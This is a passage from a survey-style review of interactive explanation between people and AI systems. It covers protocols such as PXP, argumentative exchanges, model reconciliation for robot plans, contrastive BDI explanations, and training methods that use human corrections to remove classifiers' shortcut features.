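*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* also treats these trials as empirical evidence that PXP could help design effective collaboration between people and language models. That seems too generous. Two-way intelligibility is defined by the tags each side sends, so it has no equivalent in an ordinary chat, where messages have no tags. Testing whether the protocol helps would require giving similar experts the same cases with and without it, then comparing their diagnoses or synthesis plans.

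The closest example of such a comparison comes from programming. *Engineering Scientific Assistants using Interactive Structured Induction of Programs* (Surana and Srinivasan, 2025) adapts PXP for a software engineer who builds data analysis programs for scientists. The engineer first draws a diagram that splits the task into steps, and describes in words what each step does, what it needs and what it should produce. For each step, a language model writes a program and explains it. The engineer ratifies the program, refutes it with a reason or, after several failures, rejects it.

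Surana and Srinivasan adapted the rules to their task so that the engineer never revises and the model never rejects. The model's reply counts as a revision if it changes either the program or the explanation, so a revision no longer has to bring the two sides into agreement. In a biochemistry example, the model grouped amino acids incorrectly, and the engineer explained which letter each member of the group should map to. In an astrophysics example, the "refutation" was just an error message about the ending of a file name.

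The researchers tried the system on two scientific tasks. They compared the resulting programs with ones an experienced engineer had written by hand and ones produced by prompting a language model directly or using a standard coding assistant. They report that their system let an engineer develop better programs faster. But the tags were not the only difference from ordinary prompting. The engineer had also split the task into well-specified steps, which may account for most of the benefit. Programmers also paste error messages into ordinary chats, and it is hard to see what the label "refute" would add there. A fairer test of the protocol would give two groups the same diagram and let one of them chat freely.

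### Revealing arguments one at a time

In PXP, two explanations either agree as a whole or don't, so if the radiologist accepts four of the machine's five reasons, the tag won't show which one she disputes. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) breaks explanations into separate arguments.

Each party starts with a private graph of arguments. The root is the claim in dispute, for example that a film is worth watching. Every other argument supports or attacks either the claim or another argument. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is how convincing the party finds it before considering the arguments for and against it. A scoring rule then combines the base scores into a final strength for every argument, including the claim. The party is in favour of the claim if the claim's final strength is above 0.5, against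 it if the strength is below 0.5, and neutral if it is exactly 0.5.

Rago and colleagues use a scoring rule called DF-QuAD in their examples. If an argument has base score *b*, its supporters have a combined strength *S* and its attackers have a combined strength *A*, then its final strength is

$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} b - b\,(A - S) & \text{if } A \ge S \\ b + (1-b)\,(S - A) & \text{if } S > A. \end{cases}$$

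The score moves towards 1 if the supporters are stronger and towards 0 if the attackers are. It moves by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the difference in strength between the two sides. A single supporter or attacker counts at its own strength. Two on the same side, with strengths *v* and *w*, have a combined strength of *v* + *w* − *vw*, so the total never exceeds 1.

Suppose a viewer has no prior opinion of the film and starts from a base of 0.5. She likes the lead actor, which supports the claim with a strength of 0.2. Her score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so she is in favour of watching it. Her recommender system is against it. The system reveals that the film runs for more than three hours, and she gives this attacking argument a strength of 0.6. The attack outweighs the support by 0.4, so her score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, which resolves the conflict because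 both sides are now against the film.

The parties share a graph that at first contains only the claim. In the version for people and machines, they take turns, and the machine goes first. On its turn, a party can add arguments from its private graph to the shared one, and neither party can withdraw an argument later. The other party copies each new argument into its private graph but chooses its own base score for it. Each party tells the other whether it is for or against the claim but keeps its scores and scoring rules private. The exchange ends when both take the same position or when neither has anything to add.

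The rules assume that both parties are truthful and agree on which arguments support or attack which. People and machines could easily disagree on this. For example, a viewer might think a long running time is a point in the film's favour.

Rago and colleagues also give a longer example that uses letters for the arguments, retold here as a decision about a loan. A machine's score of 0.336 is against lending to an applicant, and a loan officer's score of 0.712 is in favour. Both assessments include the applicant's short credit history, which counts against the loan, and her steady income, which counts for it. The machine also has data showing that borrowers with short histories often failed to repay, which strengthens the point about her history. The officer knows that the applicant has always paid her rent on time, which weakens that point, and that she has a permanent job, which strengthens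 the point about income.

Each side begins by revealing an argument that the other already knows, so nothing changes. The machine then reveals its data on past borrowers. The officer is sceptical and gives this argument a base score of 0.2, which lowers her score for the loan only to 0.648. If she had trusted it completely, her score would have dropped to 0.432 and she would have changed sides. Whether the argument ends the conflict therefore depends on the base score she gives it, which only she knows.

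Now the officer has to choose which argument to reveal. She rates the rent payments at 0.6 and the permanent job at 0.5, and in this example the machine's base scores match hers. Revealing the stronger argument, the rent payments, raises the machine's score for the loan only to 0.42. Revealing the permanent job raises it to 0.546, which is enough to change the machine's position on the loan. The weaker argument has more effect because of its place in the machine's graph, where the job increases the strength of the point about income from 0.40 to 0.70, while the rent payments reduce the strength of the point about credit history only from 0.92 to 0.80.

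### When an exchange of arguments explains something

Rago and colleagues list five properties that an exchange should have, because two parties could reach agreement without explaining anything. Three of these are that every argument must be connected to the rest, no chain of arguments may lead back to itself, and the same final graph must lead to the same positions, regardless of who contributed the arguments or in what order. Their rules guarantee these three, but people may not conform to the third, since they often judge an argument by who makes it. Rago and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that a base score could reflect trust in the party that contributed the argument.

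The remaining properties concern what an outsider could learn from the final graph. If somebody moved towards the claim, the graph must contain an argument for it, and if somebody moved away, an argument against it. DF-QuAD guarantees this for every conflict that ends. If the conflict doesn't end, the graph must contain arguments on both sides, so that the outsider can see what the parties disagree about. Most one-shot explanations fail this requirement because the machine lists its reasons and the person never replies.

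Rago and colleagues then ran simulations in which a program played both the human and the machine. For each run, the program generated a graph of 30 arguments, gave each side 15 of them with random base scores, and repeated this until the two sides disagreed. It also gave each side a scoring rule chosen at random from four. The simulated human either said nothing or replied with the argument she expected to have the most effect. In most runs, a confirmation bias also lowered the score she gave to every new argument by a fixed amount.

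The table shows some of the results, with each row based on 1,000 runs. The last column is the share of resolved conflicts in which the person ended up with the machine's original position.

| What the machine reveals | Score it gives the person's arguments | Simulated person | Conflicts resolved | Person took the machine's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four direct arguments, all at once | None to score | Silent, unbiased | 13.9% | 100% |
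| Up to four direct arguments, all at once | None to score | Silent, biased | 8.6% | 100% |
| Its strongest argument each turn | 0 | Replies, biased | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Its strongest argument each turn | 0.5 | Replies, biased | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Its strongest argument each turn | 1 | Replies, biased | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| The argument it expects to have most effect | 0.5 | Replies, biased | 48.4% | 41.5% |

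Rago and colleagues found that two-way exchanges resolved more conflicts than one-shot explanations. Part of the difference was due to the number of arguments, since the two sides gave about seven in total in resolved exchanges, compared with about three in one-shot explanations. When the researchers limited the machine to three arguments, the two-way exchange no longer had a statistically significant advantage, but with a limit of four it still did.

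The much larger increase in resolved conflicts came when the machine began to give weight to the person's arguments, and almost all of it came from the machine changing sides. The machine resolved the most conflicts when it gave new arguments a score of 1, but it also persuaded the fewest people. It won the person over in about 15% of all conflicts with a score of 0, 13% with 0.5 and 11% with 1 (the product of the last two columns).

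Choosing arguments by their expected effect raised the share to 20%, but only about half of the machine's contributions were the ones that would have moved the person most. The machine had to estimate each argument's effect from its own base scores because it couldn't see the person's. To do better, it would need a model of the person, which Rago and colleagues leave to future work.

These percentages don't measure how good the decisions were. The arguments and scores were random and the claims had no right answer, so changing sides made a machine neither more nor less correct. The simulated people also followed simple rules, whereas real people might lose interest or change the subject.

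### Two measures of success

PXP requires agreement on both the prediction and the reasons for it, while an argumentative exchange requires agreement only on the claim. Suppose the machine and the loan officer would both refuse an applicant, the machine because of her credit history and the officer because of her income. In Rago and colleagues' argumentative exchange this is not a conflict, so there is nothing to resolve. Under PXP the explanations don't match, so either the machine or the officer has to revise or refute. PXP is the better choice if the officer wants to know whether the machine is right for the right reasons, as the pathologist did with PEIRS. If the officer only needs a joint decision, an argumentative exchange takes less work.

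PXP and argumentative exchanges also treat failure differently. A PXP session in which the two sides only refute each other counts as unintelligible, however much each has understood. An argumentative exchange that ends in disagreement can still leave a graph of both sides' reasons. An applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal could use the graph to see which of her arguments the bank had heard and which of the bank's arguments she had failed to answer. She would still not see how much weight the bank gave each argument, because the scores are private.

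Neither measure shows whether the person now understands the machine. In a PXP session, the radiologist ratifies an explanation because it agrees with her own reading of the X-ray, and she can do that without knowing how the machine would diagnose the next one. The machine may also have reached its diagnosis in a way the explanation doesn't describe. For Rago and colleagues, the same difficulty arises before the exchange begins, because they assume that the machine's private graph is a suitable summary of the model it explains and leave open how to obtain it. If the graph omits whatever drove the model's decision, the two sides can agree on reasons that played no part in it.

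## Explaining an agent's plans and actions

An explanation of a single output, such as a diagnosis or a credit score, can start from the input, but that often doesn't work for an action that is part of a plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to carry a block from one place to another. After picking up the block, Fetch tucks in its arm. This brings the block no closer to its destination, but the robot has to drive next and could topple over with its arm out. A feature attribution for the tucking might highlight the block in the gripper, but the robot tucks in its arm because of a step it hasn't taken yet.

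The reason for an action can also lie in the agent's goal, its beliefs about the world, or the alternatives it did not choose. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that returns from an exploration and has to answer its supervisor's questions. It should be able to report which alternatives it considered, what it did and why, and where events departed from the plan.

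### Two models of one task

A planning program works from a model of the task, which lists the starting conditions, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold before it and effects. The optimal plan is the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A person watching the robot also has a model of the task and judges the plan by it. If she thinks the robot, Fetch, can drive safely with its arm out, tucking the arm in first looks to her like a waste of time.

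Chakraborti and colleagues call their approach model reconciliation. The robot explains its plan by correcting the person's model, and it looks for the smallest set of corrections after which the plan is optimal in her model too:

$$\mathcal{E}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E}} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi, M^H + \mathcal{E}) = C^{*}_{M^H + \mathcal{E}}$$

Here *π* is the robot's plan, *M<sup>H</sup>* is the person's model and *ℰ* is a set of corrections to it. *C(π, M)* is the cost of the plan in model *M*, and *C\*<sub>M</sub>* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Each correction must bring the person's model closer to the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this condition a planner could generate explanations that are false according to its own model.

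Suppose a robot has to reach a room. Corridor A would take 5 minutes and corridor B takes 8, but rubble blocks A, so the robot takes B. The person's map shows A as open, so she sees the robot spend 8 minutes on a trip that should take 5. Once the robot tells her that A is blocked, its plan is optimal in her model too. It doesn't need to tell her anything about B, because she was already right about it.

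We can add a corridor C, which would cost 6. The person believes its door is locked, but the door is open and the floor behind it has collapsed. Her model now differs from the robot's in three ways, and the robot can choose how much to tell her.

| What the robot tells her | Corrections | Is the plan optimal in her model? | Could learning more undo this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is blocked | 1 | Yes | Yes: if she hears that C's door is open, she will expect the robot to take C |
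| A is blocked, and C's floor has collapsed | 2 | Yes | No |
| Everything | 3 | Yes | No |

The formula selects the single correction. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it, and here the smallest monotonic explanation has two corrections. The choice matters for transparency because, after one correction, the person knows why the robot took B this time but is still wrong about C and could mispredict its next trip.

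Selecting corrections shortens the robot's explanation much more in some tasks than in others. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated people's models by deleting parts of the robot's model. In problems about stacking blocks and about a planetary rover, the two models differed in ten ways, and the smallest explanation contained one to three corrections. In delivery problems with five differences, it contained four or five, so the robot could leave out one correction at most. Finding the smallest set can also be slow, because the program has to solve a new planning problem for every set it tries. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

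The formula's requirement that the plan be optimal is also strict. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need this, and notes that no algorithm can always find optimal plans for hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous quantities such as fuel. A person may be content to learn that a plan works and isn't absurdly wasteful. The theory also assumes that she can plan as well as the robot. If she can't, she may not recognize that an optimal plan is optimal.

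### Doing what the person expects

The robot could avoid having to explain itself by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the person, which researchers call explicable planning. In the example, it could take corridor A and push through the rubble, which we assume would bring the cost of that route to 14. The person sees the route she expected and has nothing to ask, but the route's cost is 6 higher than necessary.

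Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two options. Their planner chooses the plan and the explanation together, so as to minimise

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \,\bigl|C(\pi, M^R) - C^{*}_{M^R}\bigr|$$

where *M<sup>R</sup>* is the robot's model and *α* sets how much extra plan cost matters compared with extra corrections. Taking B needs one correction and has no extra cost, so its total is 1. Taking A needs no correction and costs 6 extra, so its total is 6*α*. The robot should therefore take B and explain if *α* is above 1/6. A rover on Mars with very little bandwidth might have a lower *α* and do the expected thing instead.

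*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) treats communication as an action with a cost. In its example, most of the robot's actions have a cost of 10. When a message had a cost of 1, the planner produced the optimal plan with the smallest explanation. When a message had a cost of 100, the planner switched to a higher-cost plan that included opening a door, partly because the person would learn something from seeing the robot open it.

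An agent can't always follow the plan a person expects, for example when the expected route is impassable. The person's expectations can also change as she watches. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) therefore has the planner predict how each action will change what she expects next.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on people in an empirical follow-up, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot and explained routes through a disaster site to a teammate whose map was wrong. Those free to say as much as they liked mostly corrected every difference between the maps. Those asked to say as little as necessary mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. Both groups were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some students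 also compared the route's cost with that of a route the teammate might have preferred.

In a second study, 27 people played the robot's commander and judged whether its routes were the best available. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Most players who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The right answer was "optimal" whenever the explanation was complete, so a player who trusted any route that came with an explanation would have done well. The partial explanations are a better test. On some maps they showed only that the route would work, and most players recognised this. The study had no group that played without access to explanations.

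In the same study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Explicable plans, which players already expected, had a cost of 16, nearly three times that of the best plans. Players still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time, although the route was the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, but people are also imperfect planners and may not recognise an optimal route.

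### Explaining along the way

A long explanation given before the robot sets off may be hard to remember when it becomes relevant. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, spread the corrections over the execution of the plan ("online" here means during execution). The program finds the first step where the robot's plan differs from the one the person expects. Just before that step, the robot gives the corrections that make the step fit the person's expectations. The program then works out what plan the person would expect with those corrections, and repeats the process for the next difference. In the corridor example, the robot would mention the rubble as it reached the turning for A.

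A later correction to the person's model can make an earlier step look wrong again. One version of the method therefore chooses corrections that keep the whole plan so far consistent with what the person expects. Another considers only the next action, on the assumption that a busy person won't look back. A third allows for several equally good plans in the person's model and explains a step only if it fits none of them.

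To test the method, Zakershahrak and colleagues asked 150 online workers to supervise a simulated rover and flag questionable actions. Two of the plan's 30 actions were random ones that the researchers had inserted. The instructions left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate the camera, so sensible actions could look odd. Workers also had to solve spatial puzzles, which made the task more demanding.

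| When the rover explained | Actions judged correctly | Actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Corrections split at random and spread over the trip | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Online, keeping the whole plan so far consistent | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Online, next action only | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Online, any equally good plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The online groups did significantly better than the other two and reported a lower mental workload. The random split did worse than explaining everything at the start, so breaking an explanation into pieces is not enough. The benefit probably comes from hearing each correction when it matters. The three online versions did not differ significantly, although the last one needed only three corrections, compared with five in the explanation at the start.

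Zakershahrak and colleagues take the lower number of flagged actions as a sign of greater trust. Since accuracy also rose, at least part of that trust was justified, but even the best group flagged about three sound actions. The researchers also discarded the responses of people who failed to find the two inserted actions, which left 94 of the 150. This removed careless workers but may also have removed people whom the explanations confused or made too trusting.

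### Beliefs, desires and intentions

People usually explain what they do by what they believe and want. Some agents can do this too, because their programs contain explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The agent's beliefs are its record of the world, its desires are goals it could pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opens a window. His action can be explained by a belief (he thought someone was outside) or by a desire (he wanted to see who it was). A BDI agent can keep a log of its beliefs and goals and select from it when somebody asks about an action. If the log is accurate, the explanation is based on what the program actually used. Language-model agents have no such log by default, and the reasons they give may not match their actions.

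The log usually contains more reasons than anyone wants. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the person's question to cut them down. In his example, an agent can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you take your own card?" has six parts:

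- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred the kitchen to the shop.

If the person asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation leaves out the goal, Ann's absence and the price of the shop, because they apply equally to both cards. Either card would have got the agent into the kitchen. The answer is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. To find this answer, the program searches a tree of goals and actions for the point where the path to the actual action separates from the path to the alternative, and keeps only the reasons from there on. In tests on 1,000 random trees, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

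Winikoff then tested whether people benefit from explanations. Online participants read about a robot making pancakes and drones helping with search and rescue, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

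Participants trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.33 with none, and median trust in the drones was 3.67 and 3.5. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. Trust with either kind of explanation didn't differ significantly from trust with none. The study also asked participants whether the system had done the right thing. Neither kind of explanation made them significantly more confident than none, and in two of the six scenarios those with full explanations were significantly less confident.

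The study had roughly 35 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also measured only what people reported about themselves. Nobody had to predict what a robot would do next or spot a mistake, so the results provide little evidence about transparency. More trust isn't a benefit in itself, although Winikoff regards these systems as trustworthy.

When participants later compared the two kinds of explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. This may be because of the alternative each contrastive explanation addressed. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. That explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but not why it flipped it at that moment. Only the full explanation mentioned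 that the first side was ready. Participants couldn't state their own question, so Winikoff had in effect guessed it for them. He recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

### Guessing what the person believes

Model reconciliation depends on a much larger guess, because the robot has to know what the person believes before it can calculate which corrections she needs. The 2017 work assumes that her model is available in the same formal language as the robot's, and in the experiments the researchers knew roughly what people believed because they had supplied the wrong map or left out the facts. Outside a laboratory, if the robot wrongly assumes that the person knows about the rubble, it won't explain why it is taking B. Any explainer, including a language model in a chat, needs some picture of the listener, but a planner needs one precise enough to calculate with.

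An early workaround was to learn people's reactions instead of their beliefs. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) asked people to score robot plans and fitted a statistical model to predict those scores from how much a plan differs from the expected one. The model can help a robot choose a plan that people will accept. However, the robot can't determine from a low score which belief made the plan look strange, so it doesn't know what to correct.

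*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also doesn't assume that either the person or the robot starts with the right model. Either one can start a dialogue when something seems wrong. A language model translates between ordinary sentences and the structured facts that the robot plans with, and each side supplies what the other is missing.

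Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, avoid building a full model of the user. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks "why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", the question itself reveals that she thinks the robot can see such a cup and pick it up. A language model extracts the object and the action, and the program then makes up to four checks:

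1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it in fact perform the action now? If so, the two models don't conflict, and the robot tells her so.
3. Has it detected such an object in the scene?
4. Is some condition for the action missing? If not, the program concludes that the robot has never learned the action.

The explanation comes from whichever check accounts for the problem. This requires far less guessing about the user than building a complete model of her, but it works only when she asks a question, and only for beliefs that her question reveals. A user who doesn't know that the robot is about to do something unexpected won't ask in time.

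The user can also reply that the robot is wrong. This matters because model reconciliation treats the robot's model as correct. If that model wrongly lists a drawer as open, the robot will explain that it can't open the drawer. When the user disputes the state of a drawer or a microwave door, the program simply overwrites the robot's record with what the user said, so a mistaken user can introduce an error into the robot's model. If the robot has missed an object, a model that can interpret images looks for it in the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

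## People explaining to machines

When a user tells the wheelchair-mounted robot arm that a drawer is closed, the program changes one entry in its record. An image classifier has no such entry. It stores what it has learned about horses or diseased leaves in a large set of numbers produced by training, so a person who objects to its reasons has to build the objection into the training.

Explanatory interactive learning trains a model in a loop, which *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) breaks into steps such as explain, obtain and revise. The program picks a case, predicts its label and shows an explanation, usually a feature attribution that highlights part of an image or some words in a text. The person corrects the label, the explanation or both. The program then converts the correction into a form usable for training, retrains the model and picks another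 case.

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, distinguish three outcomes when a program shows a person a prediction and an explanation for it. If both are right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the correct label, and the program doesn't ask her to fix the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the features that the explanation wrongly highlighted. Ordinary training can't deal with this third case because the label is already correct.

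The same situation arises in PXP when the predictions match and the explanations don't, but there the machine can refute the person's reasons. In this loop it can't, so it is trained on mistaken corrections along with correct ones.

### A mark in the corner

Suppose a classifier has to tell horses from cats, and every horse photo in its training data has a photo agency's mark in the corner. It uses only two features, *s*, which is 1 if the animal is shaped like a horse, and *m*, which is 1 if the photo has the mark. The classifier calculates *z* = *s* + 3*m* − 2 and converts it into a probability of "horse" with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). A better classifier would ignore the mark and use, say, *z* = 4*s* − 2.

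| Photo | In the training data? | Probability of "horse", using the mark | Probability of "horse", ignoring the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with mark | Yes | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cat without mark | Yes | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Horse without mark | No | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Cat with mark | No | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The two classifiers give identical results on the training photos, so more photos of the same kind would never help to choose the better one. Their explanations differ because one gives the mark a weight of 3 and the other gives it 0. A person who sees the corner highlighted can label it as irrelevant.

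CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's method, turns this correction into new training examples. It copies the photo, keeps the label "horse" and changes the irrelevant feature, either at random or to another value. The faulty classifier gives the copy without a mark only a 0.27 probability of being a horse, which now counts as an error. Training has to fix this by putting more weight on shape, because raising every score would cause unmarked cats to be classified as horses. To cover cats with a mark, the program also needs corrected cat photos, which it can copy with the mark added. CAIPI works with any kind of model because it changes only the data.

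Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the data alone and change the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small parameters}}$$

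Here *n* runs over the examples, *k* over the classes and *d* over the features. The "right answers" term is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. In it, *y<sub>nk</sub>* is 1 if *k* is the correct class for example *n* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the probability the model gives to class *k*.

In the "right reasons" term, *A<sub>nd</sub>* is 1 if the person marked feature *d* as irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that feature changed slightly. Squaring it penalises sensitivity in either direction. Unmarked features add nothing to this term. The last term keeps the model's parameters *θ<sub>i</sub>* small, a standard precaution against fitting noise in the data. *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set the weight of each penalty.

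For the marked horse photo, both classifiers have a "right answers" term of −log 0.88, or about 0.13. The faulty one has a sensitivity to the mark of 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.88) = −2.28, which is about 5.2 when squared. The better one has a sensitivity of zero, so the penalty distinguishes the two classifiers even though they fit the label equally well.

Developers usually choose a setting such as *λ*<sub>1</sub> by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on photos held back from training. But if those photos have the same mark, this method favours a classifier that uses the mark. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*<sub>1</sub> until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about the same size, which in this example means a value of about 0.025.

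### Taking the cue away

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits, with a grey square added to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. The network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% when it learned from digits without squares. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

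Teso and Kersting did the same with 70,000 pictures of clothing. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training image, and 85% with three. Using the penalty also gave about 85%. A program simulated the person and marked every misleading patch correctly, so these results show what perfect corrections can achieve.

Even perfect corrections don't help every model. Teso and Kersting also used small coloured images that fitted two rules at once, and gave corrections that favoured one. A classifier designed to rely on few features moved towards that rule. Another, which tended to spread weight across many features, barely changed because it could keep using both rules.

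In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied a real scientific problem, telling healthy sugar beet plants from plants exposed to a leaf-spot fungus. They had 2,410 images of small discs cut from leaves, 504 from healthy plants and 1,906 from exposed ones. The images were hyperspectral, meaning each pixel recorded many wavelengths, including some the eye can't see. A network told the two groups apart with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group), which seemed too good for such a hard task.

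Attribution maps showed why. For leaves from exposed plants, the network focused on the agar, the nutrient jelly under the leaf discs, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar reflected light differently in the two groups. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network with the penalty, applying it to a late layer instead of the pixels. Balanced accuracy fell to 95%, but the maps now highlighted the leaf and often the spots.

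All the available leaves had been photographed on agar, so the researchers removed the cue by replacing the background of the test images with a uniform average.

| Background in the test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Real agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With two groups, 50% is no better than guessing. The retrained network was worse on the original test and better on both tests without the cue. A version using ordinary colour images fell from 89% to 87%, and the researchers never got it to ignore the background completely. Schramowski and colleagues think ordinary colours contain too little information about the disease, since the retrained hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range.

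The biologist's rule was the same for every image, so the researchers could also have blanked out the background before training. The explanations were still useful because they revealed that the agar was a problem.

The same group also tried photos of horses with a source tag in the corner, much like the small case above. After retraining, the attribution maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Only horse photos had tags, so the tag was a reliable cue on that test and ignoring it was bound to lower accuracy.

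### From showing explanations to editing them

EQUAS was a three-and-a-half-year project on systems that answer questions about images. It belonged to the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team began with explanations that people could only read, found modest benefits and moved on to explanations they could act on. The preprint adds that many other teams in the programme were getting better results with interaction.

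Static explanations helped most clearly when they were used to teach people to identify similar bird species. Learners who got only right-or-wrong feedback scored 71.1% on a later test. Those who also saw attribution maps scored 74.3%, and those who saw which small region would have changed the classification scored 78.8%. People's understanding of a system was harder to improve. Four written rules about the question-answering system's strengths and weaknesses raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.9% when they predicted whether it would answer correctly.

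The interactive results were mixed. In one experiment, a navigation program displayed its five best routes for an instruction, and a person picked the one that seemed to follow it most closely. The score for following instructions rose from 60.2% to 69.0%, although always picking the best of the five would have given 84.6%. The choices improved the program's actions, but the routes were more like candidate plans than reasons, and the program did not learn from the choices.

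In another experiment, people came closer to correcting a machine's reasons. Crowd workers saw five features used by an aircraft detector built from a single example, and chose one for the detector to count strongly against a match. They picked a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But their mistakes lowered the detector's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) so much that it changed by only 0.006 on average. People with some knowledge of the system seemed to do better.

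Corrections worked better as training data. The EQUAS team collected maps of the image regions people considered important for answering a question, and trained a model to be sensitive to those regions. With maps for 6% of the training images, the model scored 46.7% on a test designed to prevent guessing from the question's wording, compared with 41.2% for an earlier approach with the same base model. This method trains the model to use certain features, whereas CAIPI and Ross and colleagues' penalty train it to avoid others. It suits tasks where people are sure of the right reason, as they could be with the image questions but often couldn't be with the leaf-spot disease.

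### Corrections in words

A person can write to a language model to explain what is wrong with its reasoning. In a chat, this normally changes only the text the model works from, so the correction lasts no longer than the conversation. Written corrections are also hard to train on directly, because a sentence such as "you divided by the wrong total" is harder to build into a loss function than a mask over an image is.

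*InterFeedback* (2025) tests whether models that handle both images and text can use human feedback. A stronger model plays the human and responds to each wrong answer. In one condition it says only that the answer is wrong, and in the other it adds a detailed explanation. If a model improves equally in both conditions, it may just be trying another answer instead of using the explanation.

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that leading off-the-shelf models struggled to use written feedback on complex reasoning tasks. Its remedy is to train models to use corrections. A teacher model sees the solution and comments on a student model's attempt over several turns without revealing the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for using the comments well. The teacher gave the answer away in fewer than 1% of cases. After training,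 the student was better at correcting its initial errors.

In both set-ups, the person is simulated and has access to better information, and the feedback mainly repairs wrong answers. *InterFeedback* collects no feedback when a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, which is the case Teso and Kersting designed their loop to handle. A written correction also addresses only the model's stated reasoning, which may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

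### Mistaken and costly corrections

People can correct an AI's wrong reason for an answer only if they notice it. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 people a simple rule for sorting tiny black-and-white images, and showed them a simulated AI whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. People who saw no explanations, or explanations that eventually matched the correct rule, came to trust that the AI had learned the rule. Trust did not rise significantly among people who saw explanations that eventually matched a wrong rule.

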